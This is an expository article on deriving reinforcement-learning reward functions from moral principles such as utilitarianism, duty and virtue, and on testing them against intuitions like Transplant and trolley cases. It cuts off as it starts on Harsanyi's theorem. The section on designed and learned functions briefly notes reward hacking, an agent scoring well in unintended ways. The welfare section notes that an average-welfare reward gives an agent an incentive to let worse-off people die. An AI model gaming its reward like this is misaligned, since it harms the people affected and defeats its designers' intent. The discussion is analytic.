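# Designing Reward Functions from Moral Principles and Testing Them against Moral Intuitions

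## Moral principles, reward functions and moral intuitions: the basic notions

A moral reward function assigns numbers to states of the world, to actions, or to transitions (steps from one state to the next), according to how good they are by an explicitly stated moral principle. The term "reward function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Writing a principle in this form lets researchers use standard methods to calculate which acts it favours and compare those acts with what people judge to be right. The subject draws on moral philosophy, welfare economics and moral psychology as much as on computing.

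A much-discussed case, Transplant, illustrates the procedure. Five hospital patients will each die without a different organ. A sixth person, in for routine tests, has tissue that matches all five, and a surgeon could save them by taking that person's organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* adds that the recipients will recover, the source of the organs will stay secret and nobody will catch the surgeon. A reward function based on the principle that one should save the most lives could give one point for each of the six people alive at the end. Operating would score 5 and refraining 1, so the principle favours the operation, which most people find abominable.

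Some utilitarians accept the result and distrust the reaction, arguing that our intuitions evolved for normal situations and this one is highly abnormal. Others change the numbers. Suppose each death subtracts 1 point and each killing subtracts a further *k*. Operating then loses 1 + *k* points and refraining loses 5, so the surgeon should refrain whenever *k* is greater than 4. But if the five patients are dying because somebody tried to murder them, their deaths would be killings too. Refraining would then lose 5(1 + *k*) points and operating would still lose 1 + *k*, so operating scores better whatever *k* is. Most people still think operating is wrong. Another repair counts only killings by the surgeon, but the encyclopedia gives a counterexample to that too, in which the surgeon wounded the five in the first place.

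### The decision process

Transplant has one choice and two certain outcomes, but real choices have uncertain effects and lead to further choices. The usual model for them is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The notation below follows Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, with the standard value functions added.

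| Notion | In words | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| State | A description of the situation at one moment | $s \in S$ |
| Action | One of the things the agent can do | $a \in A$ |
| Transition | The chance that an action in one state leads to a given next state | $P(s' \mid s, a)$ |
| Reward | The number attached to taking that action in that state | $r(s, a)$ |
| Policy | A rule for which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities | $\pi(a \mid s)$ |
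| Discount factor | How much later rewards count relative to earlier ones | $0 \le \gamma \le 1$ |
| Return | The discounted sum of rewards from now on | $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ |
| State value | The return to expect from a state onward under a policy | $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ |
| Action value | The return to expect from taking an action and following the policy afterwards | $Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ |

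An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. An action with a lower immediate reward can have a higher value. Suppose a nurse can give a child a painful injection, with a reward of −1, or do nothing, with a reward of 0. Without the injection, the child has a 20% chance of an illness at the next step, with a reward of −30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action value of doing nothing is 0.9 × 0.2 × (−30) = −5.4, while that of the injection is −1. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe an act like the injection as bad locally and good globally. They suggest interpreting the reward as an amount of goodness or badness, and the right act as the one that belongs to the optimal policy.

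Choosing the discount factor γ means taking a view on how much future lives count, though engineers often set it below 1 just to keep an endless sum finite. Suppose one act saves one life now and another saves two lives ten steps later. At γ = 0.9 the two later lives count for about 0.70 and the first act scores higher, while at γ = 0.95 they count for about 1.20 and the second act scores higher.

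The description of the state matters in a similar way. The reward depends only on the present state and action, so a reward function can penalize breaking yesterday's promise in itself only if today's state records the promise. A designer who thinks promises bind regardless of disappointment therefore has to include them in the state. A classic utilitarian can leave them out and count only the disappointment that follows when they are broken.

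### What each family of theory would count as reward

**Consequentialist** theories make the rightness of an act depend only on its consequences, so a reward function based on one measures how well things turn out. Classic utilitarianism, the best known of these theories, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits it into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Many of these are separate decisions for someone writing a reward function, who has to choose whether to count pleasure or satisfied preferences, whose to count, whether to use the total or the average, and whether to weight everyone equally or give extra weight to the badly off.

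**Duty-based** (deontological) theories judge an act by whether it complies with a rule or duty. The matching reward function penalizes the forbidden act itself, whatever its consequences. Ghasemi and Crowley note that, in practice, engineers tend to implement duties as constraints, which make an action unavailable instead of penalizing it.

**Virtue** theories start from character traits such as honesty, fairness and temperance. A designer can reward acts that express a trait. But a trait is a lasting habit, so Ghasemi and Crowley prefer to look for it in the agent's policy, by checking whether the agent stays honest when its incentives or partners change.

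*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) gives formulas for all of these in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The formulas give the following rewards for one player, where ξ (xi) is a positive number that the designer chooses.

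| This player, other player | Payoffs | Utilitarian: sum of payoffs | Duty: never defect on someone who cooperated last round | Virtue of equality: 1 minus the payoff gap divided by the sum | Virtue of kindness: bonus for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | ξ |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | ξ |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | −ξ if the duty applied, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
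| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | −ξ if the duty applied, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

The equality reward gives mutual defection the same score as mutual cooperation, although mutual defection leaves both players worse off. A bonus of ξ for every cooperative move differs only by a constant from a penalty of ξ for every defection, so the "virtue" of kindness in this form is hard to distinguish from a duty always to cooperate. This somewhat supports Ghasemi and Crowley's complaint.

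Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that the reinforcement learning framework itself favours one family of moral theories. A learner pursues a signal much as a hedonist pursues pleasure, and picks acts by how much of it they will bring, which makes the learner "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian". This seems right about the maximising but wrong about most of the rest, because nothing in the table of definitions requires the reward to be pleasure or to include anyone but the agent. For example, a player who maximises its own payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an egoist, and one who maximises the duty column is following a rule.

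A harder problem is that the reward is a single number. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise is still a reason against it, which explains why the rescuer owes the friend an apology. In a reward function, the promise might take 1 point off a rescue worth 100. The total is 99, and nobody can tell from that number that there was a promise. Moral reasons seem to come in different kinds, and adding them up as numbers loses those differences.

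### Moral intuitions

A moral intuition is a judgement that a case is right, wrong, better or worse, which a person makes without deriving it from a theory. Philosophers disagree about why such judgements should carry any weight. Lerner and Leslie (2013) discuss two accounts. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that some moral beliefs are self-evident, and that holding one can be enough to justify rejecting beliefs that compete with it. Michael Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, that alone gives them some justification for believing it, unless something defeats that justification. Both accounts apply to general principles as well as cases. "Save the most lives" seems true to many people, so Transplant is a conflict between two things that seem true.

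Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied how ordinary people deal with that conflict. Participants marked on a sliding scale how far they agreed that in life-or-death situations one should take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives", a statement that people in earlier work had strongly endorsed. Those who had just judged Transplant agreed with it less than a control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.59 about six hours later, but only 67 of the 195 participants came back for the second session, so the size of the lasting effect is uncertain. The participants who judged Transplant had revised the principle without anyone arguing with them. Whether they should have revised their verdict instead is a question about reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements to each other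 until they cohere.

Moral intuitions also depend on things that a count of lives leaves out. Oftedal, Ravn and Dahl (2020), in *No Correlation Between Ethical Judgment in Trolley Dilemmas and Vaccine Scenarios*, gave 124 Norwegian nurses in specialist training three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. About 92% of the nurses said that one should turn a switch to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. Only 49% said that one should push a man off a bridge to stop it with his body, and even that was high compared with earlier surveys. Both acts kill one person and save five, so a reward function that counts only survivors has to score them equally. Using a person as a means does not seem to explain the difference in the nurses' answers, because 87% would turn the switch in the third version, where the side track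 loops back and the trolley stops only because it hits a man standing there.

The same nurses were much warier of a vaccine trial that would expose each consenting adult to a small risk and stood to save thousands of lives. About 24% thought the trial was justified, and their trolley answers did not predict their vaccine answers (the correlation was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Anyone who tunes a reward function to match trolley judgements therefore has little reason to expect it to match judgements about medicine.

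### Designed and learned functions

A reward function can be designed, with someone deriving its numbers from a principle, or learned, with a program estimating them from what people do or how they rate things. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, infers one from people's rankings of a model's outputs. Tennant and colleagues call the two approaches top-down and bottom-up and treat them as ends of a continuum. They argue for the middle, where an explicit principle fixes the reward and the agent learns from experience how to act on it. They found only a few existing systems there, with most work at one end or the other.

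Designed functions are easier to oversee. They are also hard to write: "harm" means such different things in different settings that a general definition for a robot remains out of reach, and a designer will miss preferences that people hold but cannot articulate. Learned functions can pick some of those up. They pick up the raters' disagreements too, and they come without guarantees, since an agent may find ways of scoring well that nobody intended. (That last problem, reward hacking, can afflict a badly written designed function just as much.)

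The difference is sharper when testing a moral principle. If a program has fitted a function to people's ratings, the function's agreement with more ratings of the same kind shows that the fitting worked. If someone derived the function from a principle without consulting the ratings, agreement is some evidence for the principle and disagreement is some evidence against it. A learned function also provides little reasoning that people could dispute. The only justification available for an act by an agent trained on feedback is, in Knoks and Slavkovik's words, that "it maximized the reward".

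### From Bentham to machine ethics

Jeremy Bentham set out the classic procedure of this kind in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. To judge an act, one starts with one person it affects and weighs each pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, and tendency to bring on further pleasures or pains. One adds up the pleasures, subtracts the pains, and does the same for everyone else affected. Certainty and nearness roughly correspond to the transition probabilities and the discount factor in the table above. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow this procedure before every decision.

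Bentham's calculus needs a common unit, which he had no way to measure. A person's choices show which of two things that person prefers, but not whether Jones wants something more than Smith wants the opposite. Welfare economists took up the problem in the twentieth century. From the late 1930s, Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed welfare functions, formulas that combine the welfare of several individuals into one number and so make the ethical assumptions explicit.

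Machine ethics, the study of how automated systems should behave towards people and other machines, took shape in the mid-2000s. It relied at first mostly on logical rules, and reinforcement learning came later. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) systematically reviews the work that combines the two fields. A search of seven databases returned 605 papers published before January 2024, and the review kept those that were about both subjects (62 by one of its counts, 48 by another). The most common technique was changing the reward function, which 22 papers did, while 8 changed the policy directly.

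Most of the papers did not state which ethical theory they were implementing, so the reviewers had to infer it. They classified about a dozen papers under consequentialism, a dozen under duty-based ethics, 13 under the values of human experts and 4 under virtue. The consequentialist count may be too high, because the reviewers put a paper there by default if it optimised something and mentioned no rules or norms. Testing was also limited. Researchers seldom shared test environments, and they generally compared an "ethical" agent with one that had no ethics, not with one built on a rival theory. In two of the papers, an agent learned to play a vegan Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", methods shaped by the moral sensitivities of whoever wrote the code. Two years later, Knoks and Slavkovik, one of whom worked on the review,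 still describe a field that sidelines moral philosophy.

### What an explicit function is good for

Writing a moral principle as a reward function requires choices that a slogan leaves open. For example, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" could mean maximizing total happiness or maximizing the number of people who become happier. These goals conflict if an act makes nine people happier by 1 point each and a tenth person less happy by 20 points, because most people gain but total happiness falls by 11.

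A written reward function can also be inspected. In 2016, David Abel and colleagues published a toy problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but can ask. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, and killing three people earns 3 if killing is right. If the two states are equally likely, and asking and wrong acts earn nothing, then (ignoring discounting) asking first is worth 2, killing at once 1.5 and baking at once 0.5. Abel and colleagues were pleased that the agent learns to ask, but Knoks and Slavkovik pointed out that in one of the states killing three people is the morally best act by the function's own standard. This would have been much harder to spot if a network had learned the reward from examples.

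*From computational ethics to morality* (2023) applies standard theorems of reinforcement learning to human conduct. According to these theorems, given the states, the actions and the reward, an optimal policy exists and agents can learn it. The paper treats that policy as an objective ethics, but this is too strong, because the theorems hold for any reward function, including an egoist's or a sadist's. Its more modest conclusion, that reflection is needed mainly on the reward function, is sound.

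Errors are also easier to show in an explicit reward function than in a vague principle. Once the function scores the surgeon's choice as 5 lives against 1, a defender of "save the most lives" cannot claim that the principle, properly understood, forbids the operation. But they can still argue that patients would avoid hospitals if word got out, and a transition model that includes this effect could make refraining the better act without any change to the reward function. The philosophers who built the case stipulated secrecy for this reason, and utilitarians often reply by disputing the stipulations rather than the arithmetic.

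## Writing a principle about welfare as a formula

According to many moral principles, an act is better when it leaves those it affects better off. Turning such a principle into a reward function requires deciding whose welfare counts, what welfare consists of, how to measure it and compare it between people, how to combine it into one number, and what to do when an act changes the number of people. This section uses the example of a choice between two distributions of welfare among three people. In A, they have 10, 10 and 1. In B, they have 6 each. A contains more total welfare, 21 against 18, but the third person does badly in it.

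### Whose welfare counts

If only one person counts, most of the other decisions no longer matter. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) writes two common welfare functions in the notation of reinforcement learning, the sum $\sum_i u_i(\pi)$ and the minimum $\min_i u_i(\pi)$, where $u_i(\pi)$ is what person *i* gets under policy π. With one person, both reduce to maximising that person's return.

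Leaving someone out of the calculation can matter more than the choice of formula. Without the third person, A is (10, 10) and B is (6, 6), and every formula in this section favours A.

Most work in this area counts only the welfare of human beings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, acknowledge that the interests of sentient animals could be included, but consider only people. They require anonymity, which means that swapping two people's welfare levels must not change the score.

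Designers who learn a reward from ratings face the same decision in another form. Halpern and Micha (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters really disagree, fitting a reward to their answers aggregates their preferences as well as producing a statistical estimate. Whoever recruits the raters then partly decides whose preferences count.

### What welfare consists in

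Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, set out the usual theories of welfare. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasurable experience, while others hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that it consists in having certain goods, perhaps friendship, understanding and freedom, whether or not one wants or enjoys them.

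To formalize the theory that welfare is getting what one wants, most theorists use preferences, which rank whole situations against each other, because counting satisfied desires gives the wrong result. Suppose two people each want a good job and a bicycle. The one who gets only the job is better off than the one who gets only the bicycle, even though each has satisfied one desire.

People's actual preferences need correcting too. Some, like a preference for giving to charity, are not about the person's own life. Some may be circular. Others rest on mistakes. Ahmed, for example, prefers to leave home at 6 because he wrongly believes that he would otherwise miss the 7 o'clock train. The standard correction is to count only the preferences about their own lives that people would have if they were rational and well informed. This makes the theory more plausible, but it makes behaviour weaker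 evidence of the preferences that count. A program that watched Ahmed, for example, would conclude that he likes leaving early.

### Taking the numbers from domain models

After a designer decides what to count, someone has to put numbers on it, and engineers mostly do this by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite published reward functions for self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranges from 10 to 1,000 points. They propose taking the values from mathematical models that specialists already use for the same decisions, which they describe as "cutting out the error-prone middle human".

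They tried this on three tasks for a drone, each on five simulated maps of 20 by 20 squares:

- **Disaster aid.** The drone chooses a route for dropping supplies. The reward comes from published regression equations that predict deaths, people affected and damage costs from an area's population, size and GDP.
- **Wildlife.** The drone crosses a game reserve. The reward falls as the gap widens between two runs of a standard predator–prey model, one with the drone's disturbance and one without.
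- **Defibrillator delivery.** The drone flies to someone in cardiac arrest. The reward follows a survival curve, $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$ after *t* minutes, which drops from 55% at one minute to 21% at five.

A programmer also wrote five reward functions by hand for each task, adjusting the numbers after each attempt. Together with the modelled version, these gave six agents per map and a total of 90 experiments.

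The modelled reward did best in the game reserve. Its drone disturbed no animals on any map, while the drones with hand-set rewards often disturbed some, despite penalties of up to 50 points. In the disaster area, it relieved more total damage than the hand-set rewards did on average on four of the five maps, though on some maps one of the hand-set versions beat it. For the defibrillator, it only equalled the best hand-set reward, perhaps because a penalty of 1 per step is enough for such a simple task.

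The comparison is somewhat biased toward the modelled rewards. One programmer wrote all the hand-set functions. Rigley and colleagues also scored damage and survival with the same models that had supplied the rewards, so some agents were in effect trained on the measures used to evaluate them.

A domain model can predict what an act does to people, but the designer still has to decide how much each effect matters. The disaster reward, for example, multiplies predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs together, so doubling the costs raises an area's score as much as doubling the deaths. It is hard to see why a utilitarian would want that, and the regression equations don't require it.

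### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Unlike a survival rate, welfare in general may not mean the same thing for every patient. A standard objection to welfare formulas is that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's.

The objection, which Bentham's calculus already faced, is most serious for preference theories. Attaching numbers to each person's preferences does not answer it, because multiplying all of one person's numbers by 10 leaves that person's preferences unchanged. If we do this for the third person in the example, A becomes (10, 10, 10) and B becomes (6, 6, 60). Both rankings then reverse, with B having the higher sum (72 to 30) and A the higher minimum (10 to 6).

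Still, some comparisons seem obvious. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the gap between them was larger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. Greaves and Lederman use these examples to separate comparisons of levels from comparisons of units. They argue that any sensible welfare function needs at least one of the two. (Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that social choice theorists have refuted this claim on a narrow reading, but defends a broader version.)

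John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, tried to derive comparisons of different people's welfare from preferences. Suppose Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Such "extended" preferences rank different people's situations on one scale, and Harsanyi held that everyone ultimately has the same ones. The philosopher Broome replies that a well-known argument for this claim confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman don't believe the claim either. They add that a theory built on extended preferences will, depending on its details, override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons undecided, or tie welfare to preference in an implausibly roundabout way.

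Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, derives a rule by taking the preference theory literally. If welfare is only the extent to which the world matches one's preferences, then two people who each have what they rank highest are equally well off, as are two people who each have what they rank lowest. Everyone's scale should therefore run from 0 to 1, provided that their preferences fit on a bounded scale. Suppose that in the example the first two people's scales ran from 0 to 20 and the third's from 0 to 10. After rescaling, A becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and B becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.6), so B has the higher sum, 1.2 to 1.1. The rule has odd results, such as counting people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss. Hausman attributes this to the preference theory and concludes that welfare must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences.

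Giving up the preference theory makes comparing people's welfare easier in principle. A hedonist can appeal to similarities between brain states, and an objective-list theorist can appeal to people's circumstances, but neither has a ready-made number for welfare.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, keep preferences and look for a common measuring stick. They call people's utilities comparable if there is some change to the world, available in larger and smaller amounts, of which *t* units raise everyone's utility by exactly *t*:

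$$u^s(\varphi_t(x)) = u^s(x) + t \quad \text{for every person } s$$

Here *x* is the state of the world and $\varphi_t(x)$ is the same state with *t* units added. For example, if each person's utility were their hours of free time plus some function of everything else, an hour of free time would be such a unit. A planner who uses only measurements in the common unit and otherwise accepts Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a social ranking then has to add up the utilities.

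But several units may fit the same preferences. For gambles over money prizes, one unit shifts probability from the worst prize to the best, and adding utilities in that unit gives the same ranking as adding them on Hausman's 0-to-1 scales. Another unit raises the chance of every prize except the worst by the same proportion. Utilities in that unit are logarithms of the 0-to-1 utilities, so adding them ranks outcomes just as multiplying the 0-to-1 utilities does. Choosing the unit therefore requires a value judgement. Sometimes there is no common unit, for instance when selfish people divide a fixed cake and no change would please all of them. Caradonna and Raines also do not claim that comparable utilities reflect what anyone feels.

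However, a designer may not need exact comparisons. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models them as an incomplete ordering, in which some people's states are comparable and others are not. In the example, suppose one unit of the third person's welfare is worth *k* units of the others'. The sum is then 20 + *k* for A and 12 + 6*k* for B, so it favours A whenever *k* is below 1.6. The minimum favours B unless *k* is above 6. Someone who is confident that *k* lies between 0.7 and 1.4 can therefore use either formula without knowing more. Relying on rough comparisons seems the most useful reply in practice, though it does not help with close cases. Here *k* is a weight on the third person, and according to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), comparisons between persons enter Harsanyi's own derivation of utilitarianism through such weights.

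### Combining welfare into one number

Assume now that the numbers in A and B are comparable. In the formulas below, $u_i$ is the welfare of person *i*, *n* is the number of people, and α is a "critical level" of welfare that a life must exceed to add to the score.

| Welfare function | Formula | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $\sum_i u_i$ | 21 | 18 | A |
| Average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$ | 7 | 6 | A |
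| Critical-level, with α = 3 | $\sum_i (u_i - \alpha)$ | 12 | 9 | A |
| Prioritarian, with $g(u) = \sqrt{u}$ | $\sum_i g(u_i)$ | 7.32 | 7.35 | B |
| Nash product | $\prod_i u_i$ | 100 | 216 | B |
| Maximin | $\min_i u_i$ | 1 | 6 | B |

The total, the average and the critical-level sum rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, and none of them depends on how welfare is distributed among people.

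**Prioritarianism** gives extra weight to gains for the badly off by applying a function *g*, which rises more and more slowly, to each person's welfare. With square roots, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the score, while going from 9 to 10 adds 0.16. B scores only slightly higher than A. Raising the third person's welfare in A from 1 to 1.05 would reverse the verdict, and so would replacing the square root (an exponent of 0.5) with an exponent of 0.52. "Priority to the worse off" does not determine which curve to use, so a designer has to choose one and should check nearby ones. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of curves, $-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i}$, that approaches the total as γ goes to 0 and maximin as γ grows. In this example, the verdict switches from A to B when γ is about 0.10.

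**Maximin** ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. It ranks (6, 6, 6) above (1000, 1000, 5.9) and treats (6, 6, 6) and (6, 9, 9) as equal. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the welfare of the next-worst-off person, and so on up.

**The Nash product** is zero if anyone's welfare is zero, so it depends heavily on which level of welfare counts as zero. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, first subtracts each player's lowest payoff in the game from their other payoffs. If A and B were the only possible outcomes, the lowest payoffs would be 6, 6 and 1, and both distributions would score 0. The welfare functions mostly agreed in the benchmark's two-player games, and its main results use only the sum.

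Total return and Nash welfare can also favor very different outcomes. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares learning agents in a simulated game called Clean Up. The learners with the highest total return produced 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. Those with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, but had a Nash welfare of 270 because they shared the harvest much more evenly. In another game, Commons Harvest, selecting for Nash welfare backfired because the learners became equal by producing less.

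The formulas also differ in how welfare must be measured. If we add 10 to every number in the example, the total and maximin rank A and B as before. But the sums of square roots become 12.26 and 12, and the products 4,400 and 4,096, so both formulas now favour A. These two formulas therefore require a meaningful zero point. The product does not require comparable units, because multiplying one person's numbers by 10 multiplies both products by 10 and does not change the ranking. Maximin requires only comparable levels, and the total requires comparable units.

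The minimum also causes a problem over time, because a reward function gives rewards step by step and a minimum, unlike a total, can't be split up that way. Suppose one person has 10 today and 0 tomorrow, and another has the reverse. Each ends up with 10, so the minimum of their totals is 10. But the minimum on each day is 0, so rewarding the minimum at every step would give this outcome the same score as if neither person had ever had anything.

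### Populations of different size

Some acts change who will exist. Suppose a fourth person with a welfare of 2 joins distribution B, making it (6, 6, 6, 2). The total rises from 18 to 20, but the average falls from 6 to 5 and, with α = 3, the critical-level sum falls from 9 to 8. The three formulas rank distributions among three people the same way, but they give different results on whether adding the fourth person is an improvement.

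Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, review the main options. By convention, zero stands for a neutral life, one that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences. Each option has a well-known cost:

- **Total** welfare rises with every life above zero, which leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that enough barely good lives outweigh any number of excellent ones.
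- **Average** welfare has no fixed bar. If everyone's welfare is −10, adding someone at −9 counts as an improvement.
- **Critical-level** sums avoid the repugnant conclusion if α is above zero, but they can favour adding bad lives over good ones. With α = 3, adding one person at −1 costs 4 points, while adding three people at 1 costs 6.

The other formulas also work poorly when the number of people changes. Adding a fourth person with welfare 2 doubles the Nash product, and adding one with welfare 0.5 halves it. A new person therefore raises the product only if their welfare is above 1, a threshold that depends on the arbitrary choice of units. Under maximin, a new person can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

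An agent rewarded at each step with the average welfare of the living has an incentive to let people with below-average welfare die. If the third person in A dies, for example, the average rises from 7 to 10. Averaging lifetime welfare over everyone who has ever lived removes this incentive, because the dead stay in the average.

Bossert and colleagues propose leaving some comparisons open. A population *u* of size *n* is at least as good as a population *v* of size *m* only if its critical-level sum is ahead by some threshold *h*, which depends on the difference in size:

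$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\alpha)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j-\alpha)\;\ge\; h(|n-m|), \qquad h(0)=0$$

(In some versions the lead has to exceed the threshold.) If α = 3 and the threshold for one extra person is 2, then (6, 6, 6) leads (6, 6, 6, 2) by only 1 point, and neither is at least as good as the other. This may fairly describe what people can honestly say about such cases. But a single reward function cannot express it, because the function gives each population a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A designer could instead use a range of critical levels and call one population better only if it scores higher at every level in the range. In this example, a range from 1 to 5 is equivalent to the threshold. The larger population scores 16 against 15 at a critical level of 1 and 0 against 3 at a level of 5, so neither population is better.

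### Preference utilitarianism in a purely physical world

All these formulas start from a list of people with a welfare number attached to each. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without the list. Our world presumably consists of physical stuff obeying physical laws, and nothing in it is labelled "agent" or "utility function", so a complete formula would have to specify how to identify the agents and what they want.

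Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton. Each cell has one of a few possible values, and a fixed rule determines the next state of all the cells from their current state. A *history* *h* is the whole sequence of states. A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with their values at one time step. A person, a rock and half a rock would all be structures in this sense.

**From structure to preferences.** A utility function *u* assigns a number to each possible history. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that a structure has that utility function as its goal:

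$$P(u \mid \text{str}) = \frac{P(\text{str} \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(\text{str})}$$

$P(\text{str} \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise *u* would pick this structure. $P(u)$ is the prior plausibility of the goal *u*, which is higher for simpler goals. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a thing as having whatever goals would make sense of it.

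Suppose, for instance, that 100 structures are possible in some region and only two goals are considered. The first is to keep a certain block of cells lit, and its prior is 0.1. The second is indifference, a utility function with the same value for every history, and its prior is 0.9. An indifferent chooser would pick each structure with probability 0.01. If a chooser who wanted the block lit would pick the observed structure with probability 0.5, then the probability that the structure has this goal is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 0.85. If 50 of the structures served the goal equally well, the chooser would pick each with probability 0.02 at most, and observing one of them would be much weaker evidence. This is why the method does not attribute the goal of increasing entropy to everything that increases it.

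**Welfare and aggregation.** A structure's welfare is the average of what all possible utility functions assign to the actual history, weighted by these probabilities. The value of the history is the sum over every structure at every time step *i*:

$$W(h) = \sum_i \;\sum_{\text{str at } i} \;\sum_u P(u \mid \text{str})\, u(h)$$

Suppose the lit block makes a history worth 10 to the structure in the example, and indifference makes every history worth 0. The structure then contributes about 8.5. Rocks should contribute almost nothing, because indifference will be by far the most probable hypothesis about them.

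With this formula, Oesterheld answers most of the questions in this section. Everything counts in proportion to how goal-directed it looks, welfare is preference satisfaction, and populations of different sizes are compared by their total welfare. But Oesterheld explicitly sets aside the problem of comparing welfare between persons. The functions *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, but 2*u* counts double in the sum, so the result depends on a scale that the theory does not specify. The sum may also count large agents a vast number of times, because a brain and the same brain minus one cell are both structures.

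Three years later Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapted the formula to a theory on which happiness is believing that one's preferences are satisfied. The change is to replace $u(h)$, the utility of the actual history, with the utility one would expect from the information stored in the structure:

$$H_{\text{str}} = \sum_u P(u \mid \text{str})\; \mathbb{E}[u(h) \mid \text{str}]$$

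If Anna's main goal in life is to preserve the environment, her welfare in the first formula depends on the state of the environment. In the second, it depends on what her memories of books, statistics and trips to the Arctic imply about the environment, so bad news makes her unhappy.

But people do not believe everything their information implies. Bob knows accident rates that imply a 0.01% chance of his dying in a car crash next year, but he considers himself a good driver and puts the chance at 0.0001%. The formula therefore underestimates his happiness. It also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although the pleasure of winning a lottery tends to fade. Oesterheld acknowledges both problems and suggests modelling the algorithm a brain runs rather than the brain's whole physical state. This would require a way to tell which algorithm a physical object is running.

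Nobody can compute either formula. The sums cover every structure, every time step and every possible utility function, and they may diverge or depend on the order of addition. The proposed prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, ranks hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that describes them, and no algorithm can compute it. Defining what a rational chooser would pick requires settling a long dispute in decision theory. Applying the result to the real world would also require translating it into actual physics and having complete information about every particle. Trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, but nobody can calculate whether they do, which makes the formulas hard even to criticise.

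## Deriving the formula from stated requirements

The welfare functions in the previous section rank A and B differently. If a designer picked one because it gave the preferred verdict, its agreement with intuitions about such cases would be weak evidence for it. In the axiomatic method, the designer instead starts by stating properties, or axioms, that any acceptable formula must have, and then proves which formulas have them.

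Suppose, for example, that the score must rise whenever anyone's welfare rises. This excludes maximin, which ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off. Suppose also that people who fare equally well under two options must not affect the choice between them. If there are at least three people and the score is continuous and anonymous, a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that the formula must rank outcomes by a sum $\sum_i g(u_i)$. The total, the prioritarian formula and (for positive welfare) the Nash product all have this form, so choosing between them requires further axioms. People can debate an axiom before they see what it implies about a particular case, although the axiom may also rest on an intuition.

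### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi used this method to argue for adding up utilities. His theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

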